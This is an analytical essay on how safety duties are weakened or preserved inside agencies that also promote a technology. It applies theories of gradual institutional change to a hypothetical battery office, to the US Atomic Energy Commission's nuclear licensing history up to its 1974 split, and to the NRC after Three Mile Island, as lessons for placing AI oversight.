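# How safety mandates are absorbed by agencies that promote technology, and what this means for AI oversight

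## Dual mandates and the theory of gradual institutional change

Governments often make an agency that already promotes a technology responsible for keeping it safe. The United States did this with nuclear power until Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and it has done similar things with aviation, securities markets and offshore oil. Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI), and the US government has put its AI testing centre inside the Department of Commerce. Political scientists have a theory of how institutions change slowly, often without any repeal, and it offers a way to work out, case by case, what tends to happen to a safety duty in such an agency.

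A promotional mandate is a legal or political duty to help an industry or technology grow. A safety mandate is a duty to protect the public from harms that the industry or technology may cause. A body with both has a dual mandate. The host institution, or host, is the older department or agency in which a government places a safety function.

Governments have ordinary reasons for combining promotion and safety in one ministry. The ministry already employs people who understand the technology, firms already talk to it, and a safety office inside it costs less and starts sooner than a new agency. A safety body without these connections may be independent but know very little. The worry is that ministers and senior officials whom parliament judges on growth will also control the safety office's budget, staff careers and publications.

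### Absorption and capture

A safety mandate is absorbed when it formally survives but its staff, rules or findings come to serve the host agency's promotional aims. Absorption differs from abolition, in which parliament repeals the mandate, and from weakness, in which the office does poor work because it lacks skill. A ministry can also quote an honest test report in an export brochure without absorbing the mandate, since good safety can sell a product. The practical way to identify absorption is to check what happens to findings that would hurt promotion.

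Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Firms exert pressure through lobbying, the prospect of later jobs, or the agency's dependence on them for information, and this can work even on an agency that has never had a duty to promote the industry. In absorption, the pressure comes from above, through the host's own officials, and it can go against the industry's wishes. Suppose manufacturers want strict tests because foreign buyers trust such tests, while a minister wants quick approvals before an election. An office that gives the minister quick approvals has been absorbed without being captured.

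The difference matters for the remedy because moving a safety office out of its host ministry ends the ministry's control over it, but firms can lobby the new agency as easily as the old one. In many cases the ministry and the industry want the same thing, and then the records may never show which of them the office was serving.

### Four ways for a rule to change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) opens with the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the chamber, but no government ever did. Instead, governments cut its powers in 1911, introduced life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary members. The chamber had been a stronghold of landowners, but it came to defend civil liberties.

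Mahoney and Thelen start from the claim that institutions distribute resources. Any set of rules leaves some people better off than others, so somebody always has a reason to change it, and those who gain from it must keep up political support to preserve it. Compliance is also open to interpretation, because nobody can foresee every situation in which officials will apply a rule or write one precise enough to cover them all. A rule also rests on shared understandings that may fade, and the people who enforce it are often not the people who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to begin in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

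That gap can strengthen a mandate as well as weaken it. In 1964, after a compromise that nearly failed, Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and more or less deliberately gave it weak powers. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on the political scientist Robert Lieberman, recount that the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

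The theory has four modes of change. Thelen had worked them out earlier with Wolfgang Streeck in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), drawing on studies of rich democracies.

Displacement is the removal of existing rules and the introduction of new ones. It can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as when market institutions in China competed with state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

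Layering means adding new rules on top of existing ones or beside them. For example, a school voucher scheme leaves neighbourhood schools in place, but over the years it may disrupt the local financing they depend on.

Drift occurs when a rule's effects change because circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. For example, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by not reallocating parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there.

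Conversion occurs when officials or courts change how they apply a rule whose wording stays the same. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 as an example. Congress meant it to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising also restrained trade.

Mahoney and Thelen separate the modes by asking what becomes of the old rules and whether new ones appear:

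| Mode | Old rules disappear | Officials neglect the old rules | Old rules take on a new effect or use | New rules appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

Much of the thinking on drift comes from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) looked at American social programmes after the 1970s, which most scholars treated as a model of stability. The programmes had mostly survived attempts to cut them, but the protection they gave had changed. Mahoney and Thelen later adapted the grid from Hacker's chapter on policy drift in Streeck and Thelen's volume to predict which mode of change will occur.

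### Vetoes, discretion and change agents

The prediction depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement have strong or weak veto possibilities (ways to block changes to it) and whether the rule gives officials much or little discretion (room to interpret or enforce it as they see fit). Each combination favours one mode of change and one kind of actor, whom Mahoney and Thelen call a change agent.

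| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering (subversives) | Drift (parasitic symbionts) |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement (insurrectionaries) | Conversion (opportunists) |

Where vetoes are strong, would-be reformers struggle to repeal a rule because someone can block them. They also struggle to convert it, because a strong defender can object to a new reading as well as to a new text. Layering gets past the defenders. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary supplementary pensions alongside. Drift gets past them too, because halting it requires passing an update, and a veto can only block action.

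How much discretion officials have depends on a rule's wording and complexity and on the behaviour it covers. If a law gives unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", an official has to decide what counts as seeking work. American workplace safety law has produced very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforced it.

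Mahoney and Thelen do not discuss dual mandates, but their grid suggests how one might affect a safety rule. Officials with two duties and no instruction about which comes first face goal ambiguity, which gives them discretion. A dual mandate should therefore make a safety rule more prone to drift where the rule has strong defenders, and to conversion where it has weak ones. Separating the duties would remove the ambiguity. A clause in the statute that ranks safety first might also remove it, provided that courts and parliament hold the agency to it.

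The change agents differ in whether they want to keep an institution and whether they obey its rules. Insurrectionaries openly want to get rid of it and do not always obey them. Subversives also want it gone, but they follow the rules and make changes at its margins. Under Brazil's military government, health reformers built a municipal system inside the existing one, and it became fully established when democracy returned. Opportunists have no fixed preference and use whatever the rules allow. A Socialist government in France wrote a package of 1981 laws to strengthen trade unions, but employers used them to set up competing forms of staff representation inside the firm.

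Parasitic symbionts depend on an institution's survival but exploit it in ways that defeat its purpose. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land documents to people who trusted such documents. Politicians did nothing about the abuse and then copied it, and as forgeries spread, they eroded the trust the fraud depended on. Mahoney and Thelen also describe mutualistic symbionts, who break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit and so tend to strengthen it. All of these are roles, and the same official may play different ones towards different rules.

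### A safety office in an industry ministry

In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) objected that scholars had named drift, conversion and layering without giving clear empirical signs to tell them apart, and proposed observable indicators. An invented case shows what such signs could look like in budgets, staff lists, rules and publications.

A hypothetical ministry of industry has promoted home batteries for twenty years. After a fatal fire, parliament adds a Battery Safety Office to the ministry, with 50 staff and its own budget line. The office must test every large battery model before sale and publish the results, and it may ban any model it finds unsafe. For the ministry, this is layering, because parliament adds a new duty while leaving the promotional charter in force. The safety rules can then undergo their own changes over time.

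Suppose first that a parliamentary committee protects the safety office and the law spells out every test, so the ministry can neither repeal the rules nor interpret them loosely. Instead, it secures a new regulation that lets a maker sell a battery for two years on a provisional certificate while the full test is pending, and it sets up a Competitiveness Unit to issue the certificates. This is layering, because the ministry adds the new regulation alongside the testing law and leaves that law unchanged. The safety office's budget holds steady while the unit's budget grows, and some of the office's engineers move to the unit. Full test reports still come out, but two years after the batteries go on sale.

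Now suppose the committee stays, but the law lets the office decide how thoroughly to test. The market grows from 40 models to 400, while the office's budget, headcount and rules stay the same. The office still publishes 40 full reports a year, which once covered every model and now cover one in ten. The rest are checked only on paper. This is drift, which Hacker and colleagues define as deliberately holding a rule in place while its context shifts. An observer therefore needs evidence that somebody could have updated the rule and chose not to. Here, that evidence is a request for more inspectors that the ministry never passed on. The people responsible are probably export officials, who want the office's seal because foreign buyers trust it, but who also keep the office short of staff. Like the Kenyan swindlers, they are eroding the trust they depend on.

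Conversion requires a weaker committee and a vague law. A new minister tells the office to call a battery unsafe only if it performs worse than foreign rivals, and to lend its laboratory to domestic makers. Total spending and headcount stay the same, but laboratory hours shift from enforcement to advice, and recruits from trade promotion replace fire engineers. The internal guidance changes under the same statute. The office publishes as much as before, but it now issues rankings of domestic against foreign models, and warnings that mostly concern imports.

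If the committee is weak and the law is tightly written, the ministry's best course is to have parliament repeal the law and pass another. The budget line closes, the staff leave or transfer, and the test reports stop. This kind of displacement abolishes the safety duty if the new law leaves it out. The duty is absorbed if it survives on paper and the ministry's promotion staff now carry it out. Displacement can also rescue the duty, if the new law sets up an independent safety agency.

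An observer who read only the statutes would notice layering and displacement but miss drift and conversion, which can both leave the law, the total budget and the headcount unchanged. To tell drift from conversion, the observer has to look at what the staff do, which changes under conversion but stays much the same under drift even as the industry changes.

### Objections to the theory

Scholars can often name the mode of gradual change only once the change is over, and the name may then add little. Beland and Powell, writing on social policy, note that terms such as layering and drift often describe a change without explaining it. Van der Heijden (2013), in *Different but equally plausible narrative*, told the story of one policy change through three theories to show what a single theory can miss. This is a risk for a history of safety agencies, because anyone who looks for absorption in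 a ministry's past will probably find a mode to fit it.

The categories also overlap. Mahoney and Thelen define layering as the addition of rules that change how the original rules work, but in their table, layering does not change the effect of the old rules. Slow displacement, in which new institutions compete with old ones, can look much like layering in its early years. The US minimum wage is harder to classify. Hacker and colleagues use it as their simple example of drift, because Congress has not tied it to inflation and rising prices erode its value. But a fixed wage leaves officials almost no discretion, so it would count as layering under Mahoney and Thelen's 2010 grid. The later account by Hacker and colleagues makes drift depend on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its context and how easily opponents can block an update. This account fits safety rules better, since many of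 them contain fixed thresholds that become outdated.

Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017), in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that had applied the theory of gradual institutional change between 2005 and 2015. They found considerable support for three longstanding criticisms: that its concepts are unclear, that its picture of agents is too static, and that it has little analytical power. They also found that scholars had responded to these problems by stretching the old concepts and coining new ones, which made the problems worse.

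Defenders of the theory have a partial answer. Mahoney and Thelen wanted to do more than classify, and their grid does allow a prediction if the analyst scores vetoes and discretion before looking at the outcome. They also accept that only concrete cases can test it. Rocco and Thurston propose better measurement. Even with these replies, discretion remains hard to score for almost any rule that doesn't contain a number.

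In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Capoccia raises a deeper objection. If people can always reinterpret rules and rebuild coalitions, institutions become so changeable that they explain very little, and the theory cannot account for a rule that keeps working. Capoccia identifies two conditions under which the people in charge of an institution can hold off change.

One is the use of the same categories across connected laws. Postwar Germany distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatens the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". Lawmakers and judges used that distinction in the rules on parties, on speech and assembly, and on the hiring of civil servants. The rules caused bitter disputes, and a request in 2001 to ban the far-right NPD failed because the police had placed many informers in the party. The distinction has nonetheless changed little in about sixty-five years.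 Capoccia's explanation is that judges and officials risk their reputations when they depart from a category that the public has accepted.

The other condition is control over timing. Public interest in reform rises after a scandal and then falls, so whoever decides when reform comes up can wait until interest fades. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, unusual press attention led the government to call for less protection for large shareholders. Talks with managers' associations took two years, the press lost interest, and business lobbying then kept even a mild compromise from becoming law.

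The two conditions have opposite effects on a safety mandate. If "unsafe" means the same thing in licensing, liability and procurement law, a minister will find it hard to make one office interpret the word differently, and that office may keep its character for decades inside an agency that promotes the technology. But if the host agency controls the timetable for reform, it can also wait for anger over an accident to fade and keep reformers from taking the office away. Capoccia offers this argument as a complement to Mahoney and Thelen, who already hold that stability takes continual political work. It does mean that we should not treat absorption as the natural outcome of a dual mandate.

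### Evidence against absorption

A finding that hurts the host and still takes effect is the best evidence that absorption has not happened. If the Battery Safety Office bans the best-selling domestic model during an export drive and publishes the result on time, and the ministry lets the ban stand, the safety mandate is working. A single ban could be for show, but regular bans would be hard to dismiss that way if they came at about the rate at which insurers or foreign regulators find faults in the same products. It would also count against absorption if the office's staff grew with the market, or if the ministry itself proposed tighter rules when the technology changed.

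Some records look like absorption but have another cause. Enforcement by OSHA and the National Labor Relations Board has swung widely from one president to the next, though neither agency has a duty to promote an industry. A drop in enforcement at a dual-mandate agency is therefore weak evidence of absorption unless comparable single-purpose agencies had no similar drop in the same years. If lawmakers made an office weak from the start, its host agency had little to absorb. Capture is the better explanation when an office yields to firms on matters where its host was indifferent or wanted the opposite.

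Inaction is the hardest part of a safety office's record to interpret. If an office bans nothing for five years, it may have given up, or manufacturers may have learned to fix faults before they apply for approval. Draft reports, unpublished test results and departing staff's reasons for leaving could show which explanation is right, but the host agency usually holds those files. If it doesn't release them, outsiders have to rely on statistical comparisons between agencies with combined missions and agencies with single ones.

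## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power from 1954 until Congress abolished it in 1974. Its internal files are unusually open for a host agency, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety work, later hired historians to go through them. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, and Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, both report that the NRC put no limits on what the historians could read or conclude. But the NRC employed them, and their accounts are fairly kind to the AEC's safety staff.

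### Three duties in one agency

Congress created the AEC in 1946, after almost a year of argument over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy. Mazuzan and Walker recount that the law gave five civilian commissioners a government monopoly over fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) and made weapons their main business, with peaceful uses second. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck 1983) reports that military programmes took most of the budget for two decades.

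By 1954 officials in Washington feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian nuclear industry first. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own reactors under an AEC licence. Congress also told the AEC to encourage companies to take part and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. This was layering, because Congress added both civilian duties to a weapons programme that continued as before. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the three duties proved incompatible in one agency.

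The Act required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define how much protection was adequate. The AEC's licensing rules were only slightly more specific. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. To get the permit, it had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at the chosen site "without undue risk". Engineers were still trying out several designs and had little experience with power reactors, so the AEC judged each application separately. In 1956 the chairman of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

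Safety therefore depended heavily on officials' discretion, and few people could stop them from using it badly. Walker describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had sole charge of atomic legislation, as one of the most powerful committees in Congress. It was the obvious body to check the AEC, but it wanted reactors even faster than the AEC did. In 1956 two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and it lost narrowly. Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts conversion when vetoes are weak and officials have wide discretion, as was the case here.

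The AEC was keener on reactors than most of the companies it regulated. Utilities doubted that nuclear plants would make money soon, and a General Electric manager threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped to insure it. The AEC had to attract companies with research subsidies and a seven-year waiver of fuel-use charges. Regulatory capture is therefore a poor explanation for the agency's safety decisions in these years.

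### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes more plutonium than it consumes. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

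The advisory committee told the commissioners privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule, and it urged the AEC to experiment more with breeders first.

The advisers' conclusions came out by accident, while the AEC was asking Congress for money. In June 1956 a congressman accused Chairman Lewis Strauss of having little private construction to show. Strauss replied that he would attend the Fermi groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commissioners had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed what the advisers had concluded. The AEC offered the Joint Committee their report on the condition that it stay confidential, but the committee would not agree. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy at all.

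The AEC's own licensing staff was more hopeful than the advisers, because the company had agreed to run tests on the open questions. The staff recommended a permit, and on 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue it, with Murray against. The commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit to stress that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

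This was conversion, because the commissioners took a permit meant for plants that already offered reasonable assurance of safety and used it for a plant that they expected to offer that assurance later.

Three labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court sided with them in 1960. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Act left the AEC free to postpone its definitive safety finding until the operating licence stage, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favour the company over the public.

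Part of the reactor's core melted in October 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. No dangerous release reached the public. The accident supports the advisers' view that the AEC knew too little about breeders, but it doesn't show whether the site was unsafe.

### Separation inside the agency

After the 1956 vote, the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had his staff study whether promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. They advised against separation for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed giving the advisory committee a statutory basis, publishing its reports on licence applications and requiring a public hearing on every reactor.

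The AEC opposed all three ideas. Anderson attached them to a bill the AEC badly wanted, which became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million of accident damage per reactor, and the Act added $500 million of government cover. The AEC accepted the reforms to get the insurance. This too was layering, but it strengthened the safety duty. Opponents of a reactor could now read the advisers' doubts and argue against the permit in public. In the Fermi case, nobody outside the government had been able to do this until Murray spoke up.

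Until 1961 the AEC's regulatory staff reported through the general manager, who also ran the weapons and reactor programmes. That year the commissioners separated them from the rest of the agency and put them under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commission. In 1963 the commissioners moved the regulatory staff from headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. Both steps were layering, since the AEC added a new chain of command and a new site without changing the commission above them.

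Critics objected because the same five commissioners still ran reactor development and could still review any licensing decision. The commissioners also controlled the research that the regulators relied on. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report on the bill that broke up the AEC, noted that the regulators still had no research staff of their own. The 54 people who managed reactor safety research worked on the development side, and most of the testing took place in the AEC's own laboratories. A regulator who doubted a cooling system had to rely on the development side to test it.

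### The reactor boom

American utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent.

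The staff scrutinized applications, even though these figures look like drift toward promotion. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. An office that had come to serve promotion would have reviewed applications faster.

The drift was clearer in research. The AEC had counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity even if the core melted. As reactors grew, their cores gave off more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers had not enlarged the shells in proportion. At the advisory committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force, which reported in 1967 that a melted core could break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended on cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

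The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s. The project fell years behind, partly because of weak management, and the AEC moved money from it and from other research on water-cooled reactors to the breeder programme. The advisory committee and the regulatory staff complained. The commissioners therefore knew that their licensing decisions relied on outdated knowledge and had a way to update it, but they gave priority to a new kind of reactor.

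The Senate committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Its own budget figures give a less simple picture:

| Fiscal year | Regulation ($ million) | Regulation and civilian reactor development ($ million) | Regulation's share | Nuclear plants, including planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 9 | 239 | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1970 | 12 | 229 | 5.2% | 114 |
| 1972 | 27 | 287 | 9.4% | 177 |
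| 1973 | 45 | 335 | 13.4% | 194 |
| 1974 | 54 | 386 | 14.0% | 247 |

The AEC's funding for regulation rose sixfold in five years, while the number of plants rose less than two-and-a-half-fold. Regulators were still a minority, at 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. But the neglect was worst in the 1960s, and the AEC was already correcting it when Congress took up the bill.

### Radiation limits

For radiation exposure, the AEC used numerical dose limits from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a body of experts with no legal power. After the committee lowered its recommended limits in the late 1950s, the AEC proposed the new figures in 1959 and brought them into force in January 1961. Officials had much less room to interpret these limits than the "reasonable assurance" standard, and the AEC kept them in line with outside expert opinion.

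In 1969 a dispute began over whether the radiation limits themselves were too high. The limit on the population's average dose was 0.17 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect). John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, estimated that if everyone received that dose, 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. For about 200 million people, the permitted dose comes to 34 million person-rem a year, so the first estimate implied one extra cancer for every 2,000 person-rem.

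The AEC objected that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from high doses to low ones. It also argued that the whole country could never receive the dose that its rules allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed that the two had greatly overstated the risk. But Gofman and Tamplin were criticizing the dose the rules allowed, while part of the AEC's answer was about the dose people would actually receive. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1 percent of that permitted in gases.

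In June 1971 the AEC proposed "design objectives" that would in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Industry representatives and many radiation specialists protested. In the theory's terms this was layering, because the AEC kept its existing dose limits and added stricter objectives to them. The change is only modest evidence that safety could override promotion, because most plants' gas releases were already below a hundredth of the old limit. Walker and Wellock add that the AEC wanted to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal, which was a promotional reason for a stricter rule.

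### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC proposed its rules for complying that December. It would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. It also postponed any such review until March 1971. The AEC mainly feared delays in licensing. It also believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and its regulators already had more applications than they could handle.

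Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The judges based their decision on the statute and the AEC's procedures, and made no finding that the plant was dangerous.

Congress had added a new duty to the AEC's existing ones, and the commissioners tried to convert it into little more than collecting other agencies' paperwork by interpreting it narrowly. This time a court had the power to block them, and it did.

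The AEC had also refused to regulate the warm water that power plants discharge into rivers and lakes, arguing that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and courts agreed. The commissioners read the law broadly when they wanted to issue the Fermi permit and narrowly on warm water and environmental review, each time choosing the interpretation that put fewer obstacles in the way of new plants.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October 1971 he told an industry meeting in Florida that the AEC would act mainly as a referee, and not to expect it to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles". His predecessors had worked under the same statute and dual mandate, so the mandate had not forced them to act as they did. But the change came seventeen years after the Act and only after a defeat in court, and many critics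 remained unconvinced.

### The core cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho site tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for cores in power reactors. They let the model's cooling water escape as if a pipe had broken, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break.

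The model differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge whether those systems would work.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. Both the Joint Committee and the utilities, which were short of power, wanted faster licensing. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, was also winning Nixon's support for the breeder, and a safety scare could have lost the programme votes in Congress. This is the strongest sign of absorption in the AEC's history, because the agency held back a safety finding that would hurt promotion, and did so for largely promotional reasons.

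Even so, the finding led the commissioners to publish interim criteria for emergency cooling in June 1971, before Price's task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria vague and meaningless. Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

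The AEC then held a single hearing to settle the question for all plants. It took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The testimony showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the criteria, and newspapers put the dispute on their front pages. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call "small but important revisions", such as lowering the maximum temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

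The criteria were another case of layering, because the AEC added specific limits to a licensing rule that had rested on judgment. They also partly corrected the drift of the 1960s. But the episode hurt the AEC more than the test results alone would have, and one critic compared letting it regulate to letting the fox guard the henhouse. Price's regulators had been formally separate for ten years, yet the commissioners above them had still diverted the research money and kept the results quiet.

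### The case for the combined agency

The strongest argument for combining promotion and safety regulation in 1954 was that almost nobody outside the AEC knew how to regulate a reactor. The 1946 Act had made the technology a state secret, so independent experts had little chance to learn it. Walker puts the AEC's workforce in 1952 at about 6,700 employees and 135,000 contractor staff, and a new safety agency would have had to hire from among them. The AEC also had its own reason to care about safety, since its officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. In 1971, Schlesinger defended the old policy by arguing that nuclear power had needed help to get started.

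Sharing laboratories and experts did help. The AEC's own researchers discovered the cooling problem, and its advisers warned it about both the Fermi reactor and the larger cores. But these examples also weaken the argument for sharing, because the AEC made its worst decisions despite having the expertise it needed. The commissioners overrode the advisers in 1956, and after 1967 they were slow to pay for tests the advisers wanted.

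Fear of an accident was not enough to correct this. Walker and Wellock find that AEC officials considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important. An accident was unlikely and might be years away, while the Joint Committee wanted reactors immediately.

The shortage of outside experts also eased with time. In 1970 the AEC, which had not studied the geology thoroughly, announced that it would bury nuclear waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas. The state geologist objected to the site, and by 1972 it was clear that the objections were sound.

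Still, an independent regulator might not have done much better in the 1950s. The AEC's licensing staff had recommended the Fermi permit and would probably have done the same in a separate agency. The Joint Committee would have pressed a new agency for quick approvals too. Separation could have helped more with the cooling tests, because an independent regulator could have set its own priorities for research spending and published results that were awkward for the breeder programme. The case for a combined agency was therefore reasonable in 1954 but weak by the late 1960s, when the industry was growing quickly and the regulators needed expensive research of their own.

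### Why Congress split the agency

Distrust alone does not explain the timing. People had discussed separate agencies since the 1950s, and critics had attacked the AEC's safety work throughout the 1960s. Yet Nixon's first plan to reorganise energy policy, in March 1971, would have moved control of the AEC's research policy and funding to a new department and otherwise left the agency unchanged.

Nixon proposed splitting the commission in June 1973, as part of a $10 billion plan for energy research. One new body, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), would develop all sources of energy, and another would license nuclear plants. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, Nixon asked Congress to take up the split first and tied it to energy self-sufficiency.

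The new research agency, ERDA, would get about 90 percent of its budget and 84 percent of its permanent staff from the AEC. Once the laboratories and reactor programmes moved there, the licensing staff would need a separate agency. Nixon's bill would have renamed what remained of the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission but changed little else. It would have kept the regulatory division as it was and let the sitting commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote.

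Distrust had more influence in the Senate, where environmental and citizens' groups told the Government Operations Committee that they wanted a stronger regulator. The committee rewrote the half of the bill that dealt with the regulator, requiring the Senate to confirm every commissioner and giving the regulator its own research office. The regulator would have to tell the public about abnormal events at nuclear plants within five days, and company officials who failed to report dangerous defects would face penalties.

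Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, give the first detailed account of how the law passed and follow both successor agencies into the early 1980s. In a notice about the book, the Department of Energy (2025) quotes Boyle, its chief historian, as saying that "various factors" lay behind the AEC's abolition. The NRC's *Our History* gives a simpler explanation, that Congress abolished the AEC because its regulatory programmes had come under strong attack. The sequence of bills fits Boyle's description better. The wish for a stronger energy research agency explains the timing of the split, while distrust of the AEC explains much of the Senate's design for the new regulator.

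Separating the regulator also had a promotional purpose. Walker and Wellock report that Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. In a 2014 post, the NRC's historian wrote that the industry and antinuclear activists both welcomed the new commission, but for different reasons.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act replaced the AEC with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which both opened on 19 January 1975, but it left the AEC's safety rules in place. The NRC inherited most of the AEC's regulatory staff along with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still did not define "adequate protection".

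## Nuclear regulators after the split, in the United States and Japan

Unlike the AEC, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, four years after the NRC opened, showed that separating regulation from promotion had changed little.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape from one of the plant's two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public. In *Three Mile Island*, Walker calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

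President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission concluded that preventing another such accident would require fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation and practices, and "above all" in its attitudes. It found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

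The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer and an NRC inspector both raised concerns, but neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

Congress had displaced the AEC in 1974, but only at the level of the statute. The staff went on working much as before.

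The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed more than the split had. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, tightened operator training and emergency planning, and sped up its plan to station inspectors at every plant. This was layering, since the NRC added the new requirements on top of existing licences. The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the same year. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s, though it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the NRC and how much to the institute.

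The Kemeny Commission also wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. It thought the commissioners managed the agency badly and that nobody was clearly in charge. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the NRC's chairman more power.

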